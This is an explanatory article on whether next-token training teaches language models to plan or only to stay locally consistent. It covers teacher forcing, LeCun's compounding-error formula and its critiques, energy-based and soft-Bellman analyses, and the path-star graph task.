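# Does next-token prediction teach language models to plan, or only to stay locally consistent?

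## How next-token training works, and why it is suspected of teaching only local consistency

A large language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build one in stages. In the first, called pre-training, the network works through an enormous collection of writing, and an algorithm adjusts it to predict each next piece of text a little better from the pieces before it. In later stages, developers train the model to follow instructions and reward it for good answers.

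People who write a proof or a joke usually have some idea of the ending when they write the opening. Researchers have debated, especially since 2023, whether pre-training gives a model anything similar. Sceptics suspect that a network trained to predict the next word learns to make each word fit the words before it, but nothing about where the text has to end up. Their opponents reply that people wrote most of the training text with a goal in mind, so a network cannot predict it well without picking up on those goals. The answer matters for long tasks, where one bad early step can ruin all the later ones. It also matters for safety, because a system that chooses its words to bring about some outcome needs different precautions from one that does not.

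### Tokens, loss and generation

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Next-token training depends on the list of possible tokens being fixed and finite. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that nobody can predict the next word of a text exactly, but a network can assign a probability to every item on a finite list.

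Take the sentence "The kettle is on the stove". Given the first five words, a model might assign a probability of 0.30 to "stove", 0.25 to "counter" and next to nothing to "moon". The text in fact continues with "stove", so the model's penalty at this point, its loss, is the negative logarithm of 0.30, or about 1.2. At a probability of 0.90 the loss would have been about 0.1, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.6. The loss for a whole text of n tokens adds up these penalties:

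Loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given the true tokens before it. After each batch of text, a separate program called the optimiser works out how much each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) contributed to the error, then shifts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes this procedure and puts the number of weights in OpenAI's GPT-3 at about 175 billion.

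*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that much of the debate has gone wrong by confusing two procedures that are both called "next-token prediction". The first, teacher forcing, is used in training. The model predicts the fifth token of a text from the true first four, even if it would have written different ones. The second, autoregressive generation, is used when someone runs the finished model. There is no true text to supply, so the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Every guess, good or bad, becomes part of what the model reads next.

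In autoregressive generation, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Such a product can represent any distribution over texts, including the distribution of texts by authors who plan. Producing tokens one at a time therefore does not by itself rule out planning, just as speaking one word at a time does not rule it out in people.

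Most current language models are transformers. At each position in the text, a transformer computes a hidden state, which is a long vector of numbers, and revises it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a position use information from the hidden states at earlier positions, but not later ones. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the final hidden state at a position. A hidden state can also hold information that later positions will use, so researchers look there for traces of words the model has not yet written.

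The network passes every token through the same number of layers. LeCun stressed in the interview that a model therefore spends as much computation per token on an easy question as on an impossible one. It can do more work on a hard problem only by writing more tokens, which is one reason to have models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

### Local consistency, look-ahead and planning

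Suppose a passenger gives a driver directions to the railway station: left at the church, straight over the roundabout, right at the lights. Every road exists, every turn is legal, and each instruction makes sense from where the previous one left the car, but the car ends up at a football ground. The directions were locally consistent, meaning that each step fitted the steps before it, whether or not it led towards the station.

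Some predictions require look-ahead, which means using information about a later step to predict the present one. For example, a passenger in the back of a taxi sees that a stranger in the front has two suitcases and keeps checking the time. The passenger guesses that the stranger is going to the station, which is on the left, so the taxi will turn left at the next junction. Similarly, a writer's choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, so a good predictor needs some estimate of that word before it appears.

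A language model plans, in the sense used here, when it produces present tokens because they help to reach a particular later token, statement or outcome. A taxi driver plans in this sense when she turns left because that helps her reach the station. A passenger who predicts the turn without influencing the route is not planning.

Two terms from the study of decision-making make the difference exact. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next step. A value function estimates how likely, or how good, the eventual outcome is from a given point, assuming a particular way of continuing. Suppose 70 of every 100 cars at the junction turn right, towards the shops. A policy copied from the traffic turns right with probability 0.7. Suppose also that a car that turns left has a 90% chance of ending up at the station if it then drives like the average car, and a car that turns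 right has a 20% chance. Those two figures are values, and a driver who uses them to get to the station turns left, even though most cars turn right. The values depend on how the car continues, because a driver who would turn round at the first opportunity has a good chance of reaching the station from either road.

A language model is by construction a policy over tokens. It is much harder to establish whether pre-training also gives it something like a value function, and whether that affects which token it outputs.

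### How the suspicion took shape

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a long study by a Microsoft Research team with early access to the model, rated it very highly but devoted a section to its lack of planning. The team attributed this weakness to the model's autoregressive design. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the team, said on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* podcast that month that when he does mathematics, he tries to come up with a whole plan before he takes the next step, and that GPT-4 could not do this.

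Cal Newport described one version of Bubeck's favourite demonstration, a small sum, in *The New Yorker* a year later. The team showed GPT-4 the equation 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. A person can try a few changes and find that replacing the 4 with a 6 works. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. Bubeck added that once the model had written a mistake, the mistake became part of its "truth", and the model produced further mistakes to justify it.

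The sum is weaker evidence about planning than it looks, because the failure is at least partly due to a lack of working space. Finding the answer takes several trial calculations, and a model that has to name the number straight away has nowhere to do them. When the Microsoft team prompted GPT-4 to write down every intermediate step first, its accuracy on sums such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157 rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and to 90% for numbers up to 200.

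Another of the team's tests is more relevant to planning. They asked GPT-4 for a poem that made sense and whose last line had the same words as its first, in reverse order. To succeed, the model had to choose the first line with the last one in mind. It opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so it had to close with "Crowd the across voice his heard I".

Others reached similar conclusions that year. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 on standard planning problems, including Blocksworld, in which the solver has to stack blocks into a given arrangement, and compared its successes with the length of the shortest correct plan. Problems that were harder by the usual measures were not reliably harder for GPT-4. The paper explained this by saying that easy and hard problems are the same to a system that "just predicts the next tokens". The data don't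 establish this explanation, since they are only counts of correct and incorrect plans. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) called it "naive" to expect general-purpose language models to plan with any success, because planning requires reasoning, which it argued GPT-4 lacked. Newport went furthest, arguing that no amount of scale or training would let such models plan, because their architecture is static, runs in one direction and cannot iterate. A reader replied under his article that this is true only of a single token. Each token is added to the input for the next, so generation does contain a loop, and a user can already ask a model to write out a plan and then follow it.

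LeCun has kept up the criticism the longest. In his slides for a 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*, he called autoregressive language models "doomed" and headed one page "no planning!". PPC Land reported that he showed the "doomed" slide again at New York University in September 2025. By then many models wrote long chains of thought before answering, but LeCun did not consider this a solution. According to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, he regards it as a very inefficient way to push a token predictor towards something like reasoning, and thinks that real reasoning manipulates an internal model of the situation. He has also extended the complaint to AI agents, saying that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their own actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

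The stronger statements were poor forecasts of how deployed systems would perform. But today's systems write out long reasoning and go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the quality of its whole answer, so their success does not settle what next-token prediction teaches on its own.

### The argument from compounding errors

LeCun's slides contain one equation in support of the word "doomed". Let e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

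P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, its chance of getting 100 tokens in a row right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 82% | 37% |

Halving a model's error rate only doubles the length of text it can produce before its chance of success falls to a given level. To have a 90% chance of getting 1,000 tokens right, a model would need an error rate of about one in 9,500 tokens. LeCun concludes in his slides that only a major redesign will fix this.

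The idea is older than language models. Researchers in imitation learning, who train machines to copy an expert's actions, had long worried that a small mistake could put the learner in a situation the expert never faced, leaving it no example to follow. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a careful version of this argument for language models from a commenter who accepted LeCun's conclusion. The commenter argued that a model is trained only on human text, but in use it continues from its own output as if a human had written that too. If it annotates a chess game, for example, it might write that the queen has been captured when she is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain this mistake. The model then continues from a position that does not exist, so its next moves make even less sense, which leads to further errors. The commenter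 thought that training on corrected mistakes would solve the problem, but that there are so many possible mistakes that the training data would have to be many times the size of the internet.

The algebra is correct, but the formula's assumptions are disputed. Miranda (2026) lists them in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman interview.

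*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the constant error rate in LeCun's formula with two rates. It cites measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. These key tokens get one error rate, e_key, and the rest get a much lower one, e_non, which shrinks as context builds up. With k key tokens out of n, the chance that the whole text is correct becomes (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If k grows more slowly than n, or stops growing, this chance falls far less steeply than LeCun's formula predicts.

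This reply is weaker than it first appears. Suppose that the average error rate stays at 1% and that all the errors fall on the 9% of tokens that are key. Each key token then has an error rate of about 11%. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 90 key tokens, and the chance of getting them all right is about 0.003%, no better than before, because the average number of errors is the same. The gentler curve depends on the claim that long texts have a smaller share of key tokens than short ones, and a fixed share of 9% does not support that claim. Arbuzov and colleagues present the claim as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

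The result changes greatly if errors are not independent. Suppose the error rate still averages 1%, so that a 1,000-token text contains ten errors on average, but errors come in bursts of twenty, as they would if one mistake spoiled a whole paragraph. The average text then contains half a burst. If bursts occur at random, about 61% of texts contain no errors, compared with 0.004% under LeCun's formula. Arbuzov and colleagues think that real errors do cluster in this way, because after a mistake at an important token the model fluently continues the wrong idea. That would explain why many long outputs are coherent even though, as Bubeck observed, GPT-4 went on to justify its mistakes.

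The sharpest objection is to the assumption that errors are never repaired. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can produce a wrong estimate, notice it, revise it and finish with the right answer. The probability of error then rises and falls, which the formula does not allow. Miranda describes the alternative as a process with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning. If a model leaves the track with probability 1% at each step and, once off it, returns with probability 10%, its chance of being on track settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the text becomes. Miranda proposes to test which curve fits real systems when a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean, catches bad steps and the model can try again. Recovery helps when only the final answer counts, but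 not when every token has to be right the first time, as in a command that takes effect as soon as the model issues it.

The commenter who had worried about drift then gave a version of the argument that does not assume errors go unrepaired. If a model's choices differ from those of human writers by a small average amount τ per token, then a typical text of n tokens by the model is less probable, as a piece of human writing, by a factor of e^(−τn). For τ = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the factor is about 1 in 22,000. The post's author accepted the mathematics but objected that the factor measures how closely whole sequences match, while a reader cares whether each step makes sense given the ones before. By the same measure, a second human author with slightly different habits drifts exponentially far from the first but can still write a good book. The discussion did not settle how well a model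 handles unfamiliar text that it has generated itself. One participant found that GPT-4 played good, legal chess for much longer than its predecessor but still eventually lost track of the board.

Bachmann and Nagarajan make the objection that matters most for planning, which is that the compounding argument concerns how a model carries out a plan during generation. The argument assumes a model that predicts each next token well when given a correct beginning. Such a model may have learned an excellent plan that it sometimes fails to carry out, and software that checks each step and backtracks could then recover the plan. Even if LeCun's formula were exactly right, it would show that long texts go wrong, not whether the model had learned to plan.

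### What training might fail to teach

A more direct form of the suspicion concerns the training itself, and several considerations feed into it.

A model can predict most tokens without planning. Once a text contains "the Prime Minister of the United", the next token is nearly certain, as are many tokens in grammatical constructions and stock phrases. The loss weights all tokens equally, so a model that predicted the routine ones perfectly but ignored the few that depend on a distant ending would still score well. The 9% figure gives a rough sense of the proportions, but it counts tokens that depend on much earlier text and could easily miss those that depend on text still to come.

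Teacher forcing also shows the model much of the answer. When a model trains on a correct route to the station, it predicts the fifth turn given the first four correct turns. Very often the fifth turn follows from the fourth and the map, so the model can learn to predict it without working out the route. Only the first turn requires knowing the whole route, and it is one token among many. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple graph puzzle on which training fails in this way.

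The loss also gives a model no reward for steering towards text that is easier to predict. Suppose two continuations are equally likely at some point in the training text, and one leads to an easy passage and the other to a difficult one. If the model gave the easy branch 60% and the difficult one 40%, its expected loss on that token would rise from 0.693 to 0.714. Its later losses would not fall, because the text is already written and the difficult passages would come up just as often. The best prediction is therefore 50–50. In a game, by contrast, a player may sacrifice a piece now for a better position later.

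The first two considerations are reasons why a model might never learn to take account of the future, while the last is a reason why even a model that does would have no incentive to influence it.

### Thinking about the future and steering towards it

Writers on AI safety call a system myopic when it ignores the future. The word covers several properties, and language models have some but not others.

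A system with cognitive myopia computes nothing about the future. Next-token training does not require this myopia and sometimes penalises it, because looking ahead can help a model predict the current token. For example, a model can better predict a strong chess player's next move by working out how the opponent will respond several moves later, and it can better choose between "a" and "an" by estimating which word will follow.

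Prediction myopia means that everything the system computes at a given token serves the accuracy of that one prediction. Transformers do not have this property either. Later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones, so training also shapes those earlier states to be useful later on. A network of limited size may even predict the current token slightly less accurately because it uses some of its capacity to prepare for a harder one. This differs from the shaded prediction above, because training does not reward the network for outputting 60% when its own computation points to 50%.

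The third property, consequence-blindness, means that a system chooses its outputs without regard to their effects. Training on a fixed body of text does push towards this, because the model's predictions cannot change that text. The push weakens once the training data include text the model itself produced, and reinforcement learning removes it, because the reward then depends on the consequences of the model's outputs.

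The passenger in the taxi may think hard about the station and predict every turn correctly, but she is still only forecasting. Suppose, though, that the car makes whatever turn she predicts. If she believes the driver is heading for the station, the car will go there, and an onlooker could not tell that she wasn't trying to reach it. Autoregressive generation connects a language model's predictions to its text in the same way. Training that rewards only prediction, and ignores the consequences of the model's outputs, can therefore still produce a model that behaves like a planner, if it predicts planners well enough.

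Research on planning therefore has to separate three questions: what the loss rewards, what a trained model computes, and how the model behaves. Mathematics can answer the first for an ideal predictor with unlimited capacity and data. That answer may not describe a trained model, because training may never find the best solution. Only experiments on hidden states can show whether a later word is present there and affects the words before it. Tests of the model's output address the third question, and GPT-4's reversed poem answers only that one, for one model in early 2023. GPT-4 may have failed because it never represented the closing line in advance, or because it represented the line in its hidden states but could not use it in time.

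## What mathematics proves about an ideal next-token predictor

An ideal next-token predictor has reached the lowest possible loss on an unlimited supply of text from some source. Nobody can build one, but its behaviour follows exactly from the loss and doesn't depend on the details of real training. At every token, it would look ahead to the end of the text, but it would not plan in the sense of choosing tokens to reach the best ending. For some kinds of text, no practical computer could run it.

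### Every token's probability is a sum over endings

Suppose a source produces only four texts. "She ate an apple" makes up 30% of them, "She ate an orange" 10%, "She ate a pear" 40% and "She ate a plum" 20%. After "She ate", the correct probability of "an" is 0.4, because the apple and orange texts together make up 40% of the total. The probability of "an" therefore depends on which fruits come later and how often.

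The same holds for any source. The probability of an opening is the total probability of all the complete texts that begin with it, and the correct probability of the next token is a ratio of two such totals:

p(next token | opening) = p(opening followed by the token) / p(opening)

Multiplying these ratios along a text cancels everything except the probability of the text itself. For the apple, 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. A full set of correct next-token probabilities therefore determines the probability of every whole text, and vice versa. This is the chain rule of probability.

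The loss obeys the same rule. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, show that the token penalties for a text add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole text. Averaged over the source, this becomes

average loss per text = entropy of the source + KL divergence of the model from the source

The entropy measures how unpredictable the source is, and no model can reduce it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for whole texts are from the true ones, and it is zero only when they match. In the fruit example the entropy is 1.280. A model that gave each article 50% but then predicted the fruit perfectly would have an average loss of 1.300. The extra 0.020 is the KL divergence, and it comes from not looking ahead. This penalty is small, which fits the suspicion that training puts little pressure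 on a model to learn to look ahead, but a model at the minimum loss would not have it.

Teacher forcing can teach a model about endings even though the model doesn't have access to the ending when it makes a prediction. This is possible because how often a word appears in a given context depends on what tends to come after it. Over many texts, "an" follows "She ate" exactly as often as a fruit beginning with a vowel comes next, so a model that matches this frequency has in effect taken the fruits into account.

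However, this source never produces "She drank", so the loss does not penalize anything a model predicts after those words. The worry that mistakes lead to further mistakes concerns openings like this one.

### How a token's score comes to contain the future

In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) worked out what this look-ahead consists of by comparing language models with energy-based models, which give each complete text a single score. To turn the scores into probabilities, one exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the results for all possible texts. An energy-based model takes endings into account because it scores only complete texts. Its drawback is that the sum is impractical to compute, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens.

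Six texts are few enough to do by hand. Let the first token be A or B and the second x, y or z, with these scores:

| Text | Score | Exponentiated score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 3 | 20.09 | 0.41 |
| Ay, Az | 0 | 1.00 each | 0.02 each |
| Bx, By, Bz | 2.2 | 9.03 each | 0.18 each |

A language model has to choose between A and B before it generates the second token. The texts that begin with A have a total weight of 22.09, and those that begin with B have 27.08, so the correct probability of B is 27.08 / 49.16, or 0.55. A language model can produce this probability by giving A a score of log 22.09, or 3.09, and B a score of log 27.08, or 3.30. The table gives scores only to finished texts, not to individual letters, so the 3.09 and 3.30 come entirely from the texts that begin with each letter.

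In general, part of a text's score may come in as each token arrives. Write r(s, y) for what the text gains immediately when token y follows the opening s. Write V(s) for the soft value of s, which is the logarithm of the total weight of everything that can follow it. The correct score for a token is then

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s followed by y)

where V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y), with the sum running over all possible next tokens y. When y ends the text, nothing follows and q is simply r. One can therefore calculate all the scores by starting at the ends of the texts and working back to the first token.

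The proof starts from the fact that the probability of y after s is proportional to the total weight of all texts that begin with s followed by y. Those texts share the factor exp r(s, y), and their remaining weights, from the tokens after y, add up to exp V. The weight of everything already written is the same for every possible next token, so it cancels. As Blondel and colleagues point out in an appendix, only the immediate score r and the future value V affect the choice.

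Researchers in reinforcement learning call this pair of formulas the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation defines the value of a position in a game as the reward for the best available move plus the value of the position it leads to. The soft version replaces "the best" with a logarithm of a sum, so having several good options raises the value. In the example, three texts begin with B and each scores 2.2, so V(B) is 2.2 + log 3, or 3.30. V is different from the values that experimenters have tried to read from a model's answer probabilities. Those values estimate the chance of ending up with a correct answer.

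The conversion also works in the other direction. Subtracting the soft values from any language model's token scores gives an energy-based model that assigns exactly the same probabilities to whole texts. The number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the text, whereas converting whole-text scores to token scores takes exponentially many steps, because it requires summing over all possible endings. Next-token training avoids computing this sum explicitly, because its minimum loss is the same as that of an energy-based model trained on the same texts.

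These results don't imply that a trained network has a separate part that computes V. Adding the same number to the scores of all the candidates for one position changes V but not the probabilities. Shifting the scores this way can even make V zero everywhere, which puts all the information into the "immediate" part. The mathematics proves that the right probabilities reflect the endings, but it doesn't show whether or how a network arrives at them.

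### Perfect look-ahead can miss the best text

The predictions in the A/B example are perfect, and each one takes all the endings into account. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, starts with B, which has probability 0.55 against 0.45 for A. Whatever it picks next, the resulting text has probability 0.18, while Ax has probability 0.41.

B is the better forecast because its three fairly good texts together outweigh A's one very good text. A planner who wanted the highest-scoring text would use the ordinary Bellman equation, which values A at 3 and B at 2.2, and would pick A. Next-token training rewards forecasting, which adds up the endings instead of looking for the best one.

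Lowering the temperature, which makes generation favour probable tokens more strongly, does not help here. Squaring the token probabilities and rescaling them raises the probability of B from 0.55 to 0.60 and lowers that of Ax from 0.41 to 0.40. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole texts would raise Ax to 0.62, but that requires comparing the texts with each other.

Trauger and Tewari (2025) studied the general problem in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*. They assumed that the next-token probabilities are exactly right and asked which way of generating text suits which purpose. Drawing each token at random from its probabilities reproduces the source's distribution exactly, so it is the right method for generating typical new text. Greedy decoding finds the single likeliest text only for some sources. Comparing several tokens at a time can help, and comparing pairs is enough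 in the A/B example, but in a longer text the likeliest next few tokens may still not begin the likeliest full text.

They also proved that no shortcut works for every source. For some sources, a program that can only get next-token probabilities from the model must check practically every possible text, so its running time grows exponentially with length. They then tested greedy decoding on random sources with eight possible tokens. Even for short texts from very predictable sources, it failed about 10% of the time to find the answer with the highest expected number of correct tokens. Access to the model's full description does not remove the difficulty. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that finding the most likely complete text can be hard even when every next-token probability is quick to compute exactly.

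An ideal predictor therefore reproduces both the planning and the failures in its source text. If 30% of the proofs in the source fail before the end, 30% of the proofs sampled from the predictor will too. Getting the best proof instead of a typical one requires an addition such as a search, a reward, or a condition on the outcome. Bayes' rule can in principle turn a condition on the outcome into new token probabilities.

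### How close a network could come

Real networks make errors, so Blondel and colleagues also asked how much these matter. Suppose that no token score, after any opening, is off by more than ε, and that texts have at most T tokens. They proved that the KL divergence between the model and the ideal is then at most

2 × T × ε

With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the limit is 20. For errors this small, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, gives a much tighter limit of T × ε² / 2, or 0.05.

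The bound's linear growth in T does not refute LeCun's exponential formula, because KL divergence is a logarithmic measure and corresponds to the exponent τn in the LessWrong discussion. The bound does show that the drift stays small if the scores are accurate enough. This condition is demanding because ε is the largest error after any possible opening, including openings that almost never occur.

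A transformer can in principle make ε as small as desired. Blondel and colleagues derive this from an earlier theorem about what transformers can represent. That theorem requires the network's internal vectors to grow with vocabulary size. The result shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them.

Their experiments used sources small enough to check every text. One had 8 possible tokens and texts of length 4, which makes 4,096 texts, and another had 4 tokens and texts of length 8, which makes 65,536. For each source they trained a transformer that predicted each token only from earlier ones and an energy-based transformer that read the whole text at once. The networks had either 3,633 or 76,609 weights. The two kinds had similar losses throughout training and reached the same loss. The first transformer's token scores also approached those the formula gives for the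 energy-based model, except when nearly all of the probability was on a single text. In that case the probabilities still matched but the scores did not, because very different scores can all give a probability close to 1.

These results confirm the algebra and show that looking only backwards did not slow learning in these cases. They provide little evidence about ordinary text, because the probabilities of the texts were arbitrary numbers, so there was nothing to reason about, and the loss covered every possible text at every step. A language model sees a tiny fraction of possible texts and has to generalise to the rest.

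Blondel and colleagues use their result to answer Bachmann and Nagarajan, who blame teacher forcing for failures of planning. If the minimum of the loss includes perfect look-ahead, they argue, the failures must come from the difficulty of reaching that minimum. This is correct about the loss, but the failures are still real, since developers only have models that training has produced. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge that a language model has a harder task than an energy-based model, which only has to judge a finished text. The language model has to estimate the combined weight of all the ways to finish the text, using only the opening.

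### Why the lowest loss defeats small tests

The chain rule applies to a model with no error. Cao and Vempala instead studied recurrent neural networks that have the lowest loss possible for their size. These networks are an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a working memory of fixed size from one token to the next.

The measure of success is a test called a distinguisher, a small program that takes an opening and the k tokens after it and outputs 0 or 1. It might check whether the brackets close, whether a sum is right, or whether a proof ends with the statement to be proved. The program is run on an opening from a real text twice, once followed by k tokens the model wrote and once by the k tokens that really came next. The difference in how often it outputs 1, averaged over all positions in the text, is the distinguisher's advantage. If a program that flags wrong sums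 flags 12% of the model's continuations and 2% of the real ones, its advantage is 0.10.

Any distinguisher with an advantage can be used to improve the model. One way is to multiply the model's probability for each flagged continuation of k tokens by e^(−0.10), or about 0.905, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Flagged continuations lose about 8.5% of their probability, and the others gain about 1.2%. Since 98% of real continuations are unflagged, real text becomes more probable on average and the loss falls. Cao and Vempala proved that an advantage of α allows the loss per token to fall by at least α²/(4k). The bound shrinks as k grows because neighbouring windows overlap, so their method corrects only one window in every k.

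The improved model must still produce one token at a time. To find a token's new probability, it has to add up the probabilities of all the k-token continuations that begin with that token, after reducing those of the flagged ones. The proof constructs a network that saves its working memory, tries every continuation on a second copy, runs the distinguisher on each one and adds up the results. This takes few extra nodes, roughly enough for the distinguisher and the second copy of the memory, but much more time.

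Suppose that training has found the lowest-loss network of a certain size, and that going to the next size up would reduce the loss by less than ε²/4k. Then no small distinguisher can have an advantage greater than ε. If one did, the correction would produce a network that fits within the next size and has a loss lower by more than ε²/4k, which contradicts the assumption. Minimising the loss rules out all such distinguishers at once, so nobody needs to identify them or train against them.

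Such a size exists because the loss can fall only by a limited amount. A model that guesses every token with equal probability has a loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and no loss can go below zero. With two possible tokens, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the loss can drop by ε²/4k at most about 2,800 times. A first size chosen at random from ten times as many candidates has a 90% chance of being suitable. The necessary size depends on k, ε and the size of the distinguishers, but not on the length of the documents.

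The theorem rules out a model that is only locally consistent, at least over k tokens. If the proofs in the source reach their conclusions and fit within the window, a model whose steps merely followed from one another would often reach the wrong conclusion, and a small program could detect this. A small program could also check the poem that GPT-4 got wrong, whose last line had to reverse its first. An ideal network trained on plenty of such poems would have to write them correctly, so GPT-4 was either far from the ideal or had seen too few of them.

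The guarantee covers less text than the paper's title suggests. Every window begins after real text, so the theorem covers only the next k tokens that the model writes. When a model writes a long document by itself, the later windows begin after its own words, and the theorem does not apply to them. Cao and Vempala present the result as an answer to the problem of accumulating errors. It answers that problem within the window, but LeCun's worry extends well beyond k tokens. The advantage is also an average over positions, so a model could fail at a few crucial places without any test showing a large advantage.

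The theorem is also limited to recurrent networks, whereas most current language models are transformers. It assumes that someone has found the best network of a given size, but real training improves the weights step by step and can get stuck before reaching it. It uses the average loss over the whole source, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many example texts a developer would need.

The most serious limit is running time. The network in the proof may need a number of steps per token that grows like (k × 2ᵏ) raised to a power proportional to k/ε². For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, taking the constant of proportionality as 1, that is about 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ steps, so nobody could ever run the network even though it is modest in size.

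### Where ideal and computable predictors part

Cao and Vempala believe that some sources make such running times unavoidable. Their example is a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". An author can easily write such a text by multiplying two primes and putting the product first. She can multiply 83 by 97, for instance, and write that the prime factors of 8051 are 83 and 97. A language model gets the product first and has to find the factors. That is easy for 8051, but nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers with many hundreds of digits on an ordinary computer, and much of cryptography depends on this difficulty.

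Once the product is on the page, the correct first digit of the smaller factor has a probability of 1. The chain rule holds, the perfect predictor exists as a mathematical function, and a small distinguisher can check an answer by multiplying, but there may be no practical way to compute the prediction. Cao and Vempala assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that no fast algorithm can factor more than 1% of such products once the numbers are large enough. Under this assumption, the texts of any fast token-by-token model must differ almost completely from the author's, by at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network in their theorem avoids this only by trying out continuations for an exponentially long time.

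The order of the text causes the difficulty. If the factors came before the product, a model could choose two primes and then multiply them. Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, show that the same thing happens with any function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Building on earlier work, they also describe exactly which sources a fast token-by-token program can imitate. In these sources, the next tokens look only a little more random to a fast program than they really are, even when the differences are added up over the whole text. When a large product comes first, it determines the digits of its factors, but those digits look random to any fast program, so the difference is large.

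Their analysis also shows that a standard transformer, unlike a human author, cannot pick an ending at random, keep it off the page and write towards it. Someone writing the factoring text can choose the primes in private and remember them while writing the product. A transformer's hidden states depend only on the text so far, and its only random choices are the tokens it outputs, so any plan it has must follow from the words already there. A little private memory would not change much, because Arnon and colleagues prove that a program without memory can imitate one with m bits of it, with an overhead that grows roughly like 2ᵐ. The overhead is a factor of about a thousand for 10 bits, but it is impractically large for the hundreds of bits in a large prime.

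A chain of thought can take the place of private memory. Asked for a large number and its prime factors, a model can first write down two primes, multiply them in its working, and then give the product and the factors in the required order. This works because the model chooses the number. If the user supplies the number, the model has to factor it, and no order of writing makes that easy. Mathematicians often find a proof before they know exactly what it will prove, then print the theorem above it. A model trained on the published text has to predict the theorem first, without the work that led to it.

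## Controlled tasks on which next-token training fails to plan

Unlike the factoring problem, some tasks have a right next token that is easy to compute. A transformer can compute it, but next-token training still doesn't produce a model that does. These tasks are artificial puzzles whose designers know every correct answer, the success rate of a blind guess and everything the model saw in training. The best known is the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan designed to test whether teacher forcing can teach a model to look ahead.

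### The path-star task

A path-star graph has one central node and several separate arms of equal length, and every node has a random number as its label. A small one with three arms might look like this:

- 40 → 17 → 62 → 8
- 40 → 91 → 25 → 33
- 40 → 56 → 4 → 70

The model reads the connections, called edges, in shuffled order: 25–33, 40–17, 62–8, 4–70, 40–91, 17–62, 56–4, 91–25, 40–56. It then reads the start, 40, and the goal, 8, and has to write the path between them: 40, 17, 62, 8.

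The model has to choose between edges only at the centre, 40. Three edges leave it, and the labels 17, 91 and 56 don't indicate which arm ends at 8. The easiest way to find 17 is to work backwards from the goal. The edge into 8 comes from 62, the edge into 62 comes from 17, and the edge into 17 comes from the centre. But the model has to write 17 before 62, so it must follow this chain in its hidden states before it writes any of it.

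Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the path. When it predicts the node after 17 during training, the correct 17 is already in its input, so it only has to find the edge that starts with 17. The same method works for every later node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

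The trick makes the backward chain harder to learn. Once the model predicts the later nodes almost perfectly, their loss is close to zero and they stop changing its weights, so the model can learn the chain only from a single token, the 17. A model that guesses among the three arms has an average loss of log 3, or 1.10, on that token, and a model that has learned the chain has a loss of zero. Looking ahead therefore lowers the loss, but only if the model works through the whole chain. A model that correctly works back from 8 to 62 and then goes wrong predicts 17 no better than one that guesses.

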